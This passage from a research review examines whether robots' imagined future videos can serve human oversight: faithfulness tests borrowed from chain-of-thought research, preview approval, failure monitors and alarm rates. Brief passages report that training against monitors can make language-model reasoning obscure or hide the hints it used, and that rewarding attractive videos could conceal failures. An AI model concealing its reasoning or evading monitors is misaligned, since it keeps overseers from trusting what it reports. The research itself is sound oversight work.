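*Do What You Say* (2025) defines a robot's faithfulness gap as a mismatch between its written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. This definition combines agreement with accuracy, since a robot can carry out its plan correctly and still drop a wet cup. The driving experiments by Foutter and colleagues test only agreement, because they compare explanations with planned trajectories that no car drives.

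An annotator compared explanations for 200 samples from two versions of the driving model Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. The later version often predicted better trajectories even when its explanation was no better, and sometimes when it was worse.

The researchers then built a critic called Pinocchio, which checks each link in the chain from scene to explanation to trajectory. They trained it on judgements from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. They used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward for training a driving planner.

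Gemini judged 61.4% of the Pinocchio planner's outputs consistent on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, compared with 57.5% for a planner whose reward came from an AI judge comparing its reasoning with an expert's, and 43.4% for one trained only to improve its trajectories. The reported gains of 4% and 18% are differences in percentage points. The Pinocchio planner's position error was about 4% larger than the trajectory-only planner's.

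Gemini provided both the labels for Pinocchio and the scores in this test, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular way of judging. The result also doesn't show whether the model relies on its explanations, since consistent explanations can still be rationalisations.

For a harder test, Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. They counted how often the explanation and the trajectory were both appropriate to the hazard, with the explanation giving the hazard as the reason. The Pinocchio planner succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and a newer version of Alpamayo in 4.6%, the reported 1.6-fold gain. That is about five scenes compared with three, a difference that could easily be chance.

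In one failure, in a scene with a cyclist, the trajectory-only planner generated text calling for the car to slow down, but its trajectory sped up. Someone reading the text would have expected the car to brake.

### Matching the tests to video

The table pairs each test of written reasoning with its nearest equivalent for imagined video.

| Test on text | Counterpart for video | What it tests | Results for video so far |
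|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short, or replace it with dots | Stop denoising early, or leave only noise | Reliance on the finished frames | Finishing the frames added at most 1.8 points of success (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Insert an error | Alter one object or movement in the video | Reliance on content | Cruder changes only: added noise and reversed order (Tang and colleagues) |
| Substitute reasoning for another goal | Substitute a video of another plan | Reliance on content | Apparently untested in joint models |
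| Reword the reasoning | Change the lighting or colours but keep the motion | Whether incidental details affect the commands | Apparently untested |
| Judge whether reasoning and action are consistent | Recover the motion from the video and compare it with the commands | Agreement | WISE scores this before the robot moves |
| Plant a hint | Add a visible cue that changes the action | Completeness | No close equivalent, because frames can't name a cause |
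| No close equivalent | Compare the video with the camera recording | Accuracy | Mostly accurate in GreenWAM's familiar scenes |

The results in the top row differ between text and video. Lanham and colleagues' language model got no benefit from dots in place of its reasoning, so the content of the reasoning mattered. Robot policies got most of the benefit of an imagined future even when the positions for it held only noise. Training may partly explain the difference, since the policies had learned to work with noisy futures and the language model had not learned to work with dots.

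The most encouraging result from text is that a language model that needs several steps to decode a hint has to write some of them down, where a reader can see them. This result is weaker support for trusting a robot policy's videos, because the policy can act on a forecast in its internal states. A hard task may make the policy depend more on that forecast without making the decoded video a better record of it.

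*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that some language models keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Similarly, DreamZero-Flash is designed to finish its commands while the video is still mostly noise.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Imagined video is much easier to check than written reasoning because the camera soon records what actually happens. If a policy generates a new chunk every 1.6 seconds, an hour of operation gives 2,250 chances to compare prediction and outcome. Neighbouring chunks are similar, so they amount to fewer than 2,250 independent tests, but a developer could still notice if the videos became less accurate. No comparable recording shows how a language model reached an answer, so researchers have to check its account by planting hints whose effect they already know.

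A video also doesn't show why the robot acts as it does. Suppose that in every demonstration the correct cup had a sticker on it, and the policy learned to reach for stickers. Its video accurately shows the gripper going to the left cup, which has the sticker. A viewer might conclude that the robot had understood the instruction, and would be surprised if someone moved the sticker and the robot reached for a different cup. Written reasoning could mention the sticker, although the hint tests suggest that it often wouldn't.

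The missing reason matters for predicting what the robot will do in a different scene, but not for predicting its next second of movement. In Zaman and Srivastava's terms, the sticker makes the video incomplete but not false.

Written plans and imagined videos also cover different spans of time. A written plan can describe a whole task, such as opening an oven, putting bread in and closing the door, so a reader might catch a wrong step well before the robot reaches it. Most imagined videos end after a second or two. But a video shows the fingers closing at a specific position, which a tester can measure and a written step like "pick up the bread" leaves out.

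The order of generation also limits the comparison between written reasoning and video. DeepThinkVLA finishes its text before it produces any actions, so Trinh and colleagues could replace the text at a single point. A joint model such as DreamZero has no such point because it generates video and actions together. Findings about written reasoning therefore apply most directly to models that generate the video first.

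People can also correct text more easily than video. In earlier work that Trinh and colleagues describe, rewriting a robot's reasoning using human feedback raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. They argue that people can read or rewrite text, but not predicted images or internal states. This is wrong about reading, since anyone can watch a decoded video, but few people could redraw one accurately enough to guide a gripper. An attacker who could edit the text could also redirect the robot, as the 20.8-point loss from wrong reasoning in their experiment suggests.

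### Rewarding a video for how it looks

Training can change whether a model's written reasoning reflects its behaviour. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, reinforcement learning increased a model's use of hints, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues cite separate work in which training against a monitor could make a model's reasoning obscure while the unwanted behaviour continued.

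They also tracked one model family, OLMo-3, through training. After a stage that taught the model to produce preferred responses, the share of followed hints that the reasoning concealed rose from 43% to 57%, even though the model followed fewer hints overall. The final stage of reinforcement learning didn't change that share significantly.

Imagined video could drift in a similar way if developers rewarded it for looking good. Suppose a robot drops a cup in 30% of attempts, and its video correctly shows a drop 30% of the time. Developers then reward attractive videos, and the judge prefers those in which the cup stays in the gripper. A common form of reinforcement learning balances the reward $r(v)$ of a video $v$ against a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $p(v)$. The best solution is

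$$p^*(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{r(v)/\beta}$$

If a video showing success earns $2\beta$ more reward than one showing a drop, the odds of showing success rise from $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$ to $2.3 \times e^2 \approx 17$. The video would then show a drop about 5% of the time, but if training left the commands unchanged, the robot would still drop the cup in 30% of attempts.

In a joint model, the same training might also change the commands, because both outputs share a network. The robot's performance could get better or worse as its videos improve. No study appears to have tested whether rewarding a robot policy's video for its appearance makes the video match the robot's behaviour less closely, although the literature is growing fast and one may exist.

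DreamTrue's training for videos without visible defects comes closest to a direct test, but it involved a simulator rather than a policy. Such a test would train two copies of a policy and reward only one for attractive video. It would then compare both copies' videos with the camera recordings, especially to count how many failures each copy's videos showed as successes.

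## Could a person use the video to oversee a robot?

A person could use an imagined video to approve a chunk of actions before the robot executes it, to stop a robot that is already moving, or to find out afterwards why the robot failed. The video must meet different requirements for each use.

| Use | What it needs most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Accuracy, especially when the plan will fail | A video that wrongly shows success leads the viewer to approve a failure |
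| Stopping a moving robot | Accuracy when the task is going well | A mismatch with the camera is a useful warning only if it is rare in good runs |
| Diagnosing a failure | Agreement and reliance | A developer needs to know whether the plan in the video produced the commands |

A person who approves a robot's actions by watching its video doesn't strictly need the robot to rely on that video when it chooses actions. A forecast from a side branch of the network is still useful if it is right. Whether the robot relies on the video matters if the person wants to redirect the robot by changing the video.

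### What people can judge from a preview

No published study seems to have shown people a WAM's imagined video and measured how well they predict, approve or veto what the robot does. The closest attempt is in an appendix to *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether the generated video helps to spot a coming error. The researchers planned to use human annotators but used two vision-language models instead. The video did not measurably help, but the labels were too unreliable to support a conclusion.

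There is better evidence on simpler previews. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions in three ways. In one, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. In another, a monitor showed a 3D model of the arm's future positions, which they could view from any angle. In the third, a headset overlaid those positions on the real table.

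| Method | Correct judgements | Sensitivity, $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the arm, with a stop button | 60% | 0.82 |
| Preview on a monitor | 66% | 0.94 |
| Preview in a headset | 76% | 1.79 |

Sensitivity ($d'$) measures how well people tell collisions from safe motions, regardless of how readily they say "collision". A person with a $d'$ of 0.94 and no bias toward either answer would catch about 68% of collisions and wrongly flag about 32% of safe motions. The headset was clearly better than the other two methods, but the monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm. Everyone watched the arm first, so practice may also have improved their results with the headset and monitor.

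An imagined video would normally appear on a flat screen, like the monitor preview, and from a fixed camera angle. But it can show a block toppling, while these previews showed only the arm and left people to work out the collision. People using the headset still misjudged about a quarter of the motions, even though the previews showed the exact path a motion planner had already fixed.

Errors in the video would add to errors in reading it. Suppose a video shows the right outcome 90% of the time, and people read videos correctly 76% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent and there are only two possible outcomes, people would predict the real outcome correctly in $0.9 \times 0.76 + 0.1 \times 0.24 \approx 71\%$ of cases.

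### Operators who take over early

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested previews with learned policies on a real robot. A headset shows the operator where the policy will move the gripper over the next 1.5 seconds. In one task, the robot has to put a carrot in a pot, and the operator takes over when the preview shows the gripper heading for the pot before picking up the carrot. The preview is a coloured path for each of the two fingertips, computed from the commands, so it shows no predicted objects or outcomes.

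The researchers then retrained the policy on the operators' corrections, comparing those made with the preview to those made by watching the robot. They used two training methods for this comparison. One teaches the policy to imitate the corrections, and the other also teaches it to prefer each correction to the plan the operator rejected.

| Task | Imitation, no preview | Imitation, with preview | Preference, no preview | Preference, with preview |
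|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Cooking the carrot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |

The preview made little difference on average with imitation, but it raised average success from 31% to 54% with preference training. The two preview columns use the same corrections, so the rejected plans must have contained useful information, which suggests that operators mostly rejected bad plans. But each figure comes from 25 attempts, and when the researchers mixed corrections from both kinds of session, preference training did worse than with either kind alone.

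The experiment measures how well the retrained policies performed, but not how many errors operators missed in the previews or how many good plans they interrupted.

### Trusting the video too much or too little

People may stop checking a display that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An imagined video may encourage this because it looks like a recording, and some models show missed grasps as successes. To measure the effect, a study would have to ask people what they expect the robot to do and how confident they are. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) does this for robots moving near pedestrians. Participants watch ten clips of about ten seconds each, predict the robot's next move, and rate their confidence and their trust in the robot. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) asks viewers what else they think a filmed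 robot can do, and whether someone is controlling it remotely. Neither study uses imagined video.

The same questions would work for a WAM. One group could see only the current camera image, a second could also see the imagined video, and a third could see the recording of what happened next. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the imagined video helps, and the third group's results would show how well people could do if the imagined video were perfect. Confident wrong answers from the second group would suggest over-trust in the video.

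Viewers might also reject good plans because the video looks odd. *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (2026) describes a video in which a chicken wing becomes distorted as the gripper closes on it. The robot carried out the corresponding grasp on the real wing. In another video, a basket had the wrong outline, but the robot followed the approach shown. The system reads the gripper's motion from the video's latents, so flaws in the decoded picture don't necessarily affect the commands.

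### The time approval takes

If a person had to watch each preview at normal speed before the robot moved, a task would take about 2.1 times as long. Ye and colleagues run DreamZero with chunks that last 1.6 seconds, and DreamZero-Flash generates each one in about 0.15 seconds. Normally the robot computes the next chunk while it executes the current one, so each chunk takes 1.6 seconds. With a person watching first, each chunk would take 0.15 seconds to generate, 1.6 to watch and 1.6 to execute, for a total of 3.35 seconds.

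The table applies this calculation to one minute of robot movement, or about 38 chunks. The judgement times in the last two rows follow from Rosen and colleagues' report that the headset saved 7.4 seconds, or 62%, compared with the monitor.

| Time to watch and judge each chunk | Total time |
|---|---|
| No approval | 1.0 minute |
| 0.8 seconds (double speed, instant decision) | 1.6 minutes |
| 1.6 seconds (normal speed, instant decision) | 2.1 minutes |
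| 2.6 seconds (normal speed, one second to decide) | 2.7 minutes |
| 4.5 seconds (as with the headset) | 3.9 minutes |
| 12 seconds (as with the monitor) | 8.6 minutes |

The last two rows may be too pessimistic, because each motion in that study crossed a whole table of blocks that partly hid one another. The other rows are probably too optimistic, because the video is still noisy after 0.15 seconds. A watchable preview would take longer to generate, and decoding it would also take time.

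The viewer could avoid the pauses by watching the next preview while the robot executes the current chunk. But by the time the robot started each chunk, the image the policy had planned it from would be at least 1.75 seconds old, and the viewer would have to watch the preview and the robot at once. The policy would also have to replan less often, because DreamZero generates about seven overlapping chunks per second, or roughly 11 seconds of preview for every second of movement.

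If the robot pauses while a person decides, the scene can change in the meantime. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that shows a preview of every motion and, once the reviewer accepts it, replays exactly that motion. The reviewer is an AI model, and the simulation stops while it decides, so the robot starts from the same state as the preview. But in a real kitchen, a cup may roll during the pause, and a robot that is pouring water can't freeze every 1.6 seconds.

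Longer previews would mean fewer decisions but no less watching, since a 16-second preview takes as long to watch at normal speed as ten 1.6-second ones. If the robot replans from fresh images during those 16 seconds, it may depart from the video the person approved, but if it doesn't, it can't react to changes. Errors also build up over a longer preview. Real camera images correct the video between DreamZero's chunks, but they can't correct a preview of events that haven't happened yet. If each 1.6-second segment had a 95% chance of being right about everything that matters, given that the segments before it were right, a ten-segment preview would be right throughout only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time.

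Reviewing only some chunks would take much less time. If a person approved one chunk in ten, the minute of movement would take about 67 seconds. Someone or something would have to choose which chunks to show, and an automatic alarm is the natural choice.

### Comparing the prediction with the camera

Software can compare each camera image with the matching imagined frame as soon as the image arrives. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe FFDC, which does this for a policy that generates 64 commands at a time. FFDC takes the latest camera image, the predicted video in latent form, the remaining commands and the instruction, and outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score falls below 0.5, the policy replans.

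On six real tasks, the robot succeeded 75.0% of the time with FFDC and 61.7% when it always executed all 64 commands. The tasks took only about two seconds longer on average with FFDC. In simulation, Wang and colleagues removed FFDC's inputs one at a time on five hard tasks. Removing the predicted video lowered success the most, from 76.4% to 71.6%, so the video evidently helped FFDC judge whether to continue.

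Simply measuring how different the images look works less well than FFDC. On RoboTwin's randomized scenes, replanning whenever the predicted and real frames looked too different gave 85.1% success, compared with 87.4% for never checking and 88.2% for FFDC. The difference can be larger for a harmless change in lighting, which can alter the whole picture, than for a slipping grasp, which may alter only a few pixels.

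Tests of other prediction models show the same weakness. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) compares changing an object's colour with giving the model the wrong action, after matching the two for how much they change the image. For the model DINO-WM, the colour change raised the prediction error about 16 times as much as the wrong action did. The total error was still higher with the wrong action, because scenes with movement had more error to begin with. An alarm based on prediction error would therefore have to distinguish real problems from colour changes and ordinary movement.

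The error can also be high when nothing strange has happened. In one pair of videos from *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), three models had larger errors for a physically possible event than for an impossible one, measured where the impossible event occurred. The researchers suggest that the video of the possible event may have contained more motion, but they haven't tested this.

Comparing the predicted video with the camera footage also misses any failure that the policy predicts correctly, which happened in nearly all the failures from familiar scenes that Sidorov and colleagues reviewed. It also misses a robot that stalls and predicts a still scene. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) describes a monitor, TempoWAM, that could catch such cases. It estimates how far the next few commands would advance the task and replans if progress is too slow, even if every predicted frame matches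 the footage.

Other monitors don't need the policy's own video. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector for failures that are already visible with a forecast of the risk from the proposed actions. *Foresight* (2026) gets its forecast from a separate action-conditioned model, and *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that runs independently of the policy. These monitors could also work with a VLA, which doesn't generate video. A separate monitor can still be wrong, but it may be less likely to make the same mistakes as the policy.

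### How many alarms are right

Even a fairly good alarm can give mostly false warnings if failures are rare. In a hypothetical example, a robot fails 10 of 100 attempts. An alarm that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 20% of the successes would give 26 warnings, 18 of them false.

| | Robot fails | Robot succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |

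Only 8 of the 26 alarms are right, or about 31%. A person who stops the robot at every alarm interrupts 18 good attempts in order to prevent 8 failures. If all stops are equally bad and each correct stop prevents the failure, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile when a failure is more than $26/8 = 3.25$ times as bad as a stop. A dropped glass is probably more than 3.25 times as bad as a five-second pause.

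The false alarms add up over an attempt. If an attempt has 20 chunks and the checks are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.1% per chunk would flag 20% of successful attempts.

*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* describes a real system of this kind, FAVOR, which keeps the predicted frames and compares them with the camera images using a trained network that also receives the executed commands. The researchers set its threshold so that it would flag 5% of successful episodes. On LIBERO, it caught 97.1% of failures, compared with 67.6% for a detector that uses only PSNR. The percentages fit a test set with 34 failures, of which FAVOR would have caught 33. If the test set was that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

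The policy failed in only 2.15% of episodes. At these rates, 1,000 episodes would produce about 21 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 30% of alarms would be right. FAVOR detects failures far better than the detector in the hypothetical example, but its alarms would be right about as often because failures are much rarer. On the changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus, where the policy fails 27.4% of the time, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make 88% of alarms right. Those rates may not hold there, because unfamiliar scenes could also cause more false alarms.

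The 97.1% figure doesn't measure whether the warnings came in time. The researchers gave each episode its highest score from any moment, so an alarm after the cup had fallen would still count as a correct detection. That is good enough for sorting recordings, but a person overseeing the robot needs the alarm early enough to stop it before it does damage.

### After an alarm or a veto

Stopping a robot doesn't complete its task, so FAVOR follows an alarm with a correction. A vision-language model uses the predicted frame and the current image to write a short instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle", which the policy then tries to follow. These corrections raised success on LIBERO from 97.85% to 98.10%, about ten extra successes in 4,000 episodes. FAVOR detected nearly all the failures in its detection test, but the corrections prevented only a small share of failures on LIBERO.

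Part of the difficulty is that the policy largely ignored its instructions. A person who vetoes a plan and tells the robot to do something else could face the same problem. FAVOR strengthens the instruction by changing how the policy generates its video:

$$\hat{v} = v(\varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[v(\ell) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $v(\ell)$ is the direction in which the network would denoise the video given the instruction $\ell$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the direction with an empty instruction. With $\gamma = 1$, the policy follows $v(\ell)$ as usual. A larger $\gamma$ exaggerates the difference the instruction makes.

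In one test, the correction was "pick up the cup". With $\gamma = 1$, the new video was nearly identical to the old plan. With $\gamma = 3$, the arm left its old path but didn't grasp anything, and with $\gamma = 5$ it grasped the cup. This use of imagined video is promising because a person could check whether the robot's plan follows a correction before letting it continue. The check is more informative for FAVOR's policy than for one that generates video in a side branch, because FAVOR's policy generates the video first and then derives the commands from it.

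### What the frames leave out

A camera image doesn't show force. A gentle grip on a thin glass may look the same as one tight enough to crack it, until the glass breaks. Depth is also hard to judge, which is one reason Jiang and colleagues drew their previews in a headset. The video also leaves out anything beyond the camera's view, such as a person's hand approaching from the side or the robot's elbow swinging towards a shelf.

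The video also leaves out anything that happens after the chunk ends. Abbas and colleagues ran three WAMs on simulated placement tasks, in chunks of about two seconds, and let each run continue after the robot had placed the object. The requested arrangement was stable at some point in 43.2% of runs, but at the end of only 21.8%. In some tasks the arrangement was already correct at the start, so some of the drop came from robots disturbing a scene they should have left alone. A viewer could correctly approve a video of a cube arriving behind a bowl and not see that the robot would move it away a few seconds later.

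The video also leaves out the reason for an action, which can be as small as the wording of the instruction. In one task, the robot had to move a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box. It succeeded in 20 of 24 runs when the instruction said that the mustard should be to the right of the box, and in 2 of 24 when it said, equivalently, that the box should be to the left of the mustard. A video could show the bottle going the wrong way, but it wouldn't show that the wording was the cause.

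A video can still show mistakes that a score for reaching the goal misses. In another run, the cube ended up behind the bowl because the robot had moved the bowl, which counted as a stable placement. A person watching would have seen the robot pick up the wrong object.

### Asking about other actions

Gaggar and colleagues argue that auditing a robot requires predictions that a person can read and that are right about alternative actions as well as the chosen one. An auditor wants to understand the robot's decisions by asking what would have happened if it had acted differently, without running every option on hardware. The researchers consider written reasoning readable but an unreliable guide to a robot's movements. They think WAMs and other models with decodable predictions are best suited to this kind of audit.

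Suppose a robot plans to reach quickly past a glass, and a person asks for a video of a slow reach too. If the glass stays upright in both videos, the slow reach may be no safer, or the model may show an upright glass whatever the arm does. The person can't tell which from the videos. A developer could find out beforehand by running both reaches in a simulator and checking whether the outcomes differ in the same way as the videos.

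A person who only wants to veto bad plans needs an accurate forecast of the proposed action chunk, but not of the alternatives. However, the plans most worth vetoing are often unlike the demonstrations, and predictions tend to be worse for such plans. Testing the model on alternative actions can reveal these errors before anyone depends on the video.

Many policies can't be used to answer such questions. Of the four WAMs that Gao and colleagues tested, only Cosmos Policy and Streaming-WAM had released versions that could predict the results of actions supplied from outside the policy. With the other two, a person could at most view the policy's chosen plan. Gaggar and colleagues didn't include a WAM in their experiments, so their results support testing alternatives but don't show that any WAM's video would pass such a test.

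They also point out that a model with a poor decoder can still plan well. So a prediction may be sound even when the picture is blurred or distorted, as with the chicken wing.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Diagnosis is the easiest of the three uses to support, because a developer doesn't have to decide within a second or two and can measure the predicted video's accuracy against the camera recording. In one of FAVOR's examples, the predicted frames show a bottle in the gripper, but the camera shows that the gripper doesn't have it. Comparing the two shows when the grasp failed, which would be harder to find from a list of commands.

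Explaining the failure takes more work. NVIDIA recommends inspecting the video frames, but these can explain the policy's commands only if the policy relied on the frames to produce them. After a failure, a developer has time to test this by restoring the starting state in a simulator, changing the video and checking whether the commands change.

The decoder can mislead a developer too. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that plans in latent form while it is still learning. Its decoded plans show the model gradually learning that a block moves only when touched. The researchers suggest that such pictures can help people see whether the robot's predictions, rewards or estimates of long-term value need more training. But they trained the decoder separately and used it only for display, so a strange picture could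 come from the decoder.

### Faster policies with nothing to watch

Developers have a good reason to stop generating the video. Zhang and colleagues note that using a video model's intermediate features, without generating a complete video, can greatly reduce the computation needed to run a policy. Fast-WAM already runs without generating future video. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists two more such designs. World Tokens removes the video branch after training, and LaWAM predicts its visual goals in latent form without reconstructing future pixels.

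Generating only commands, without the video, saves more time in some models than in others. Ye and colleagues found that it would hardly speed up DreamZero, because the model spends most of its time on repeated passes through its very large network.

Automatic monitoring doesn't require a watchable video. An FFDC check takes 0.015 seconds because it works on latents, while a check that first decodes the frames into pixels takes 1.16 seconds. A fast robot could therefore be monitored automatically without producing a video for a person to watch. NVIDIA already describes the video as something its policy "can also output" alongside the actions.

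A compromise would be to save the predicted latents and decode them only after an alarm or a failure. This would preserve a record for diagnosis with little loss of speed, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to approve each plan in advance. It also requires a policy that predicts future latents, which Fast-WAM doesn't do when it controls a robot.
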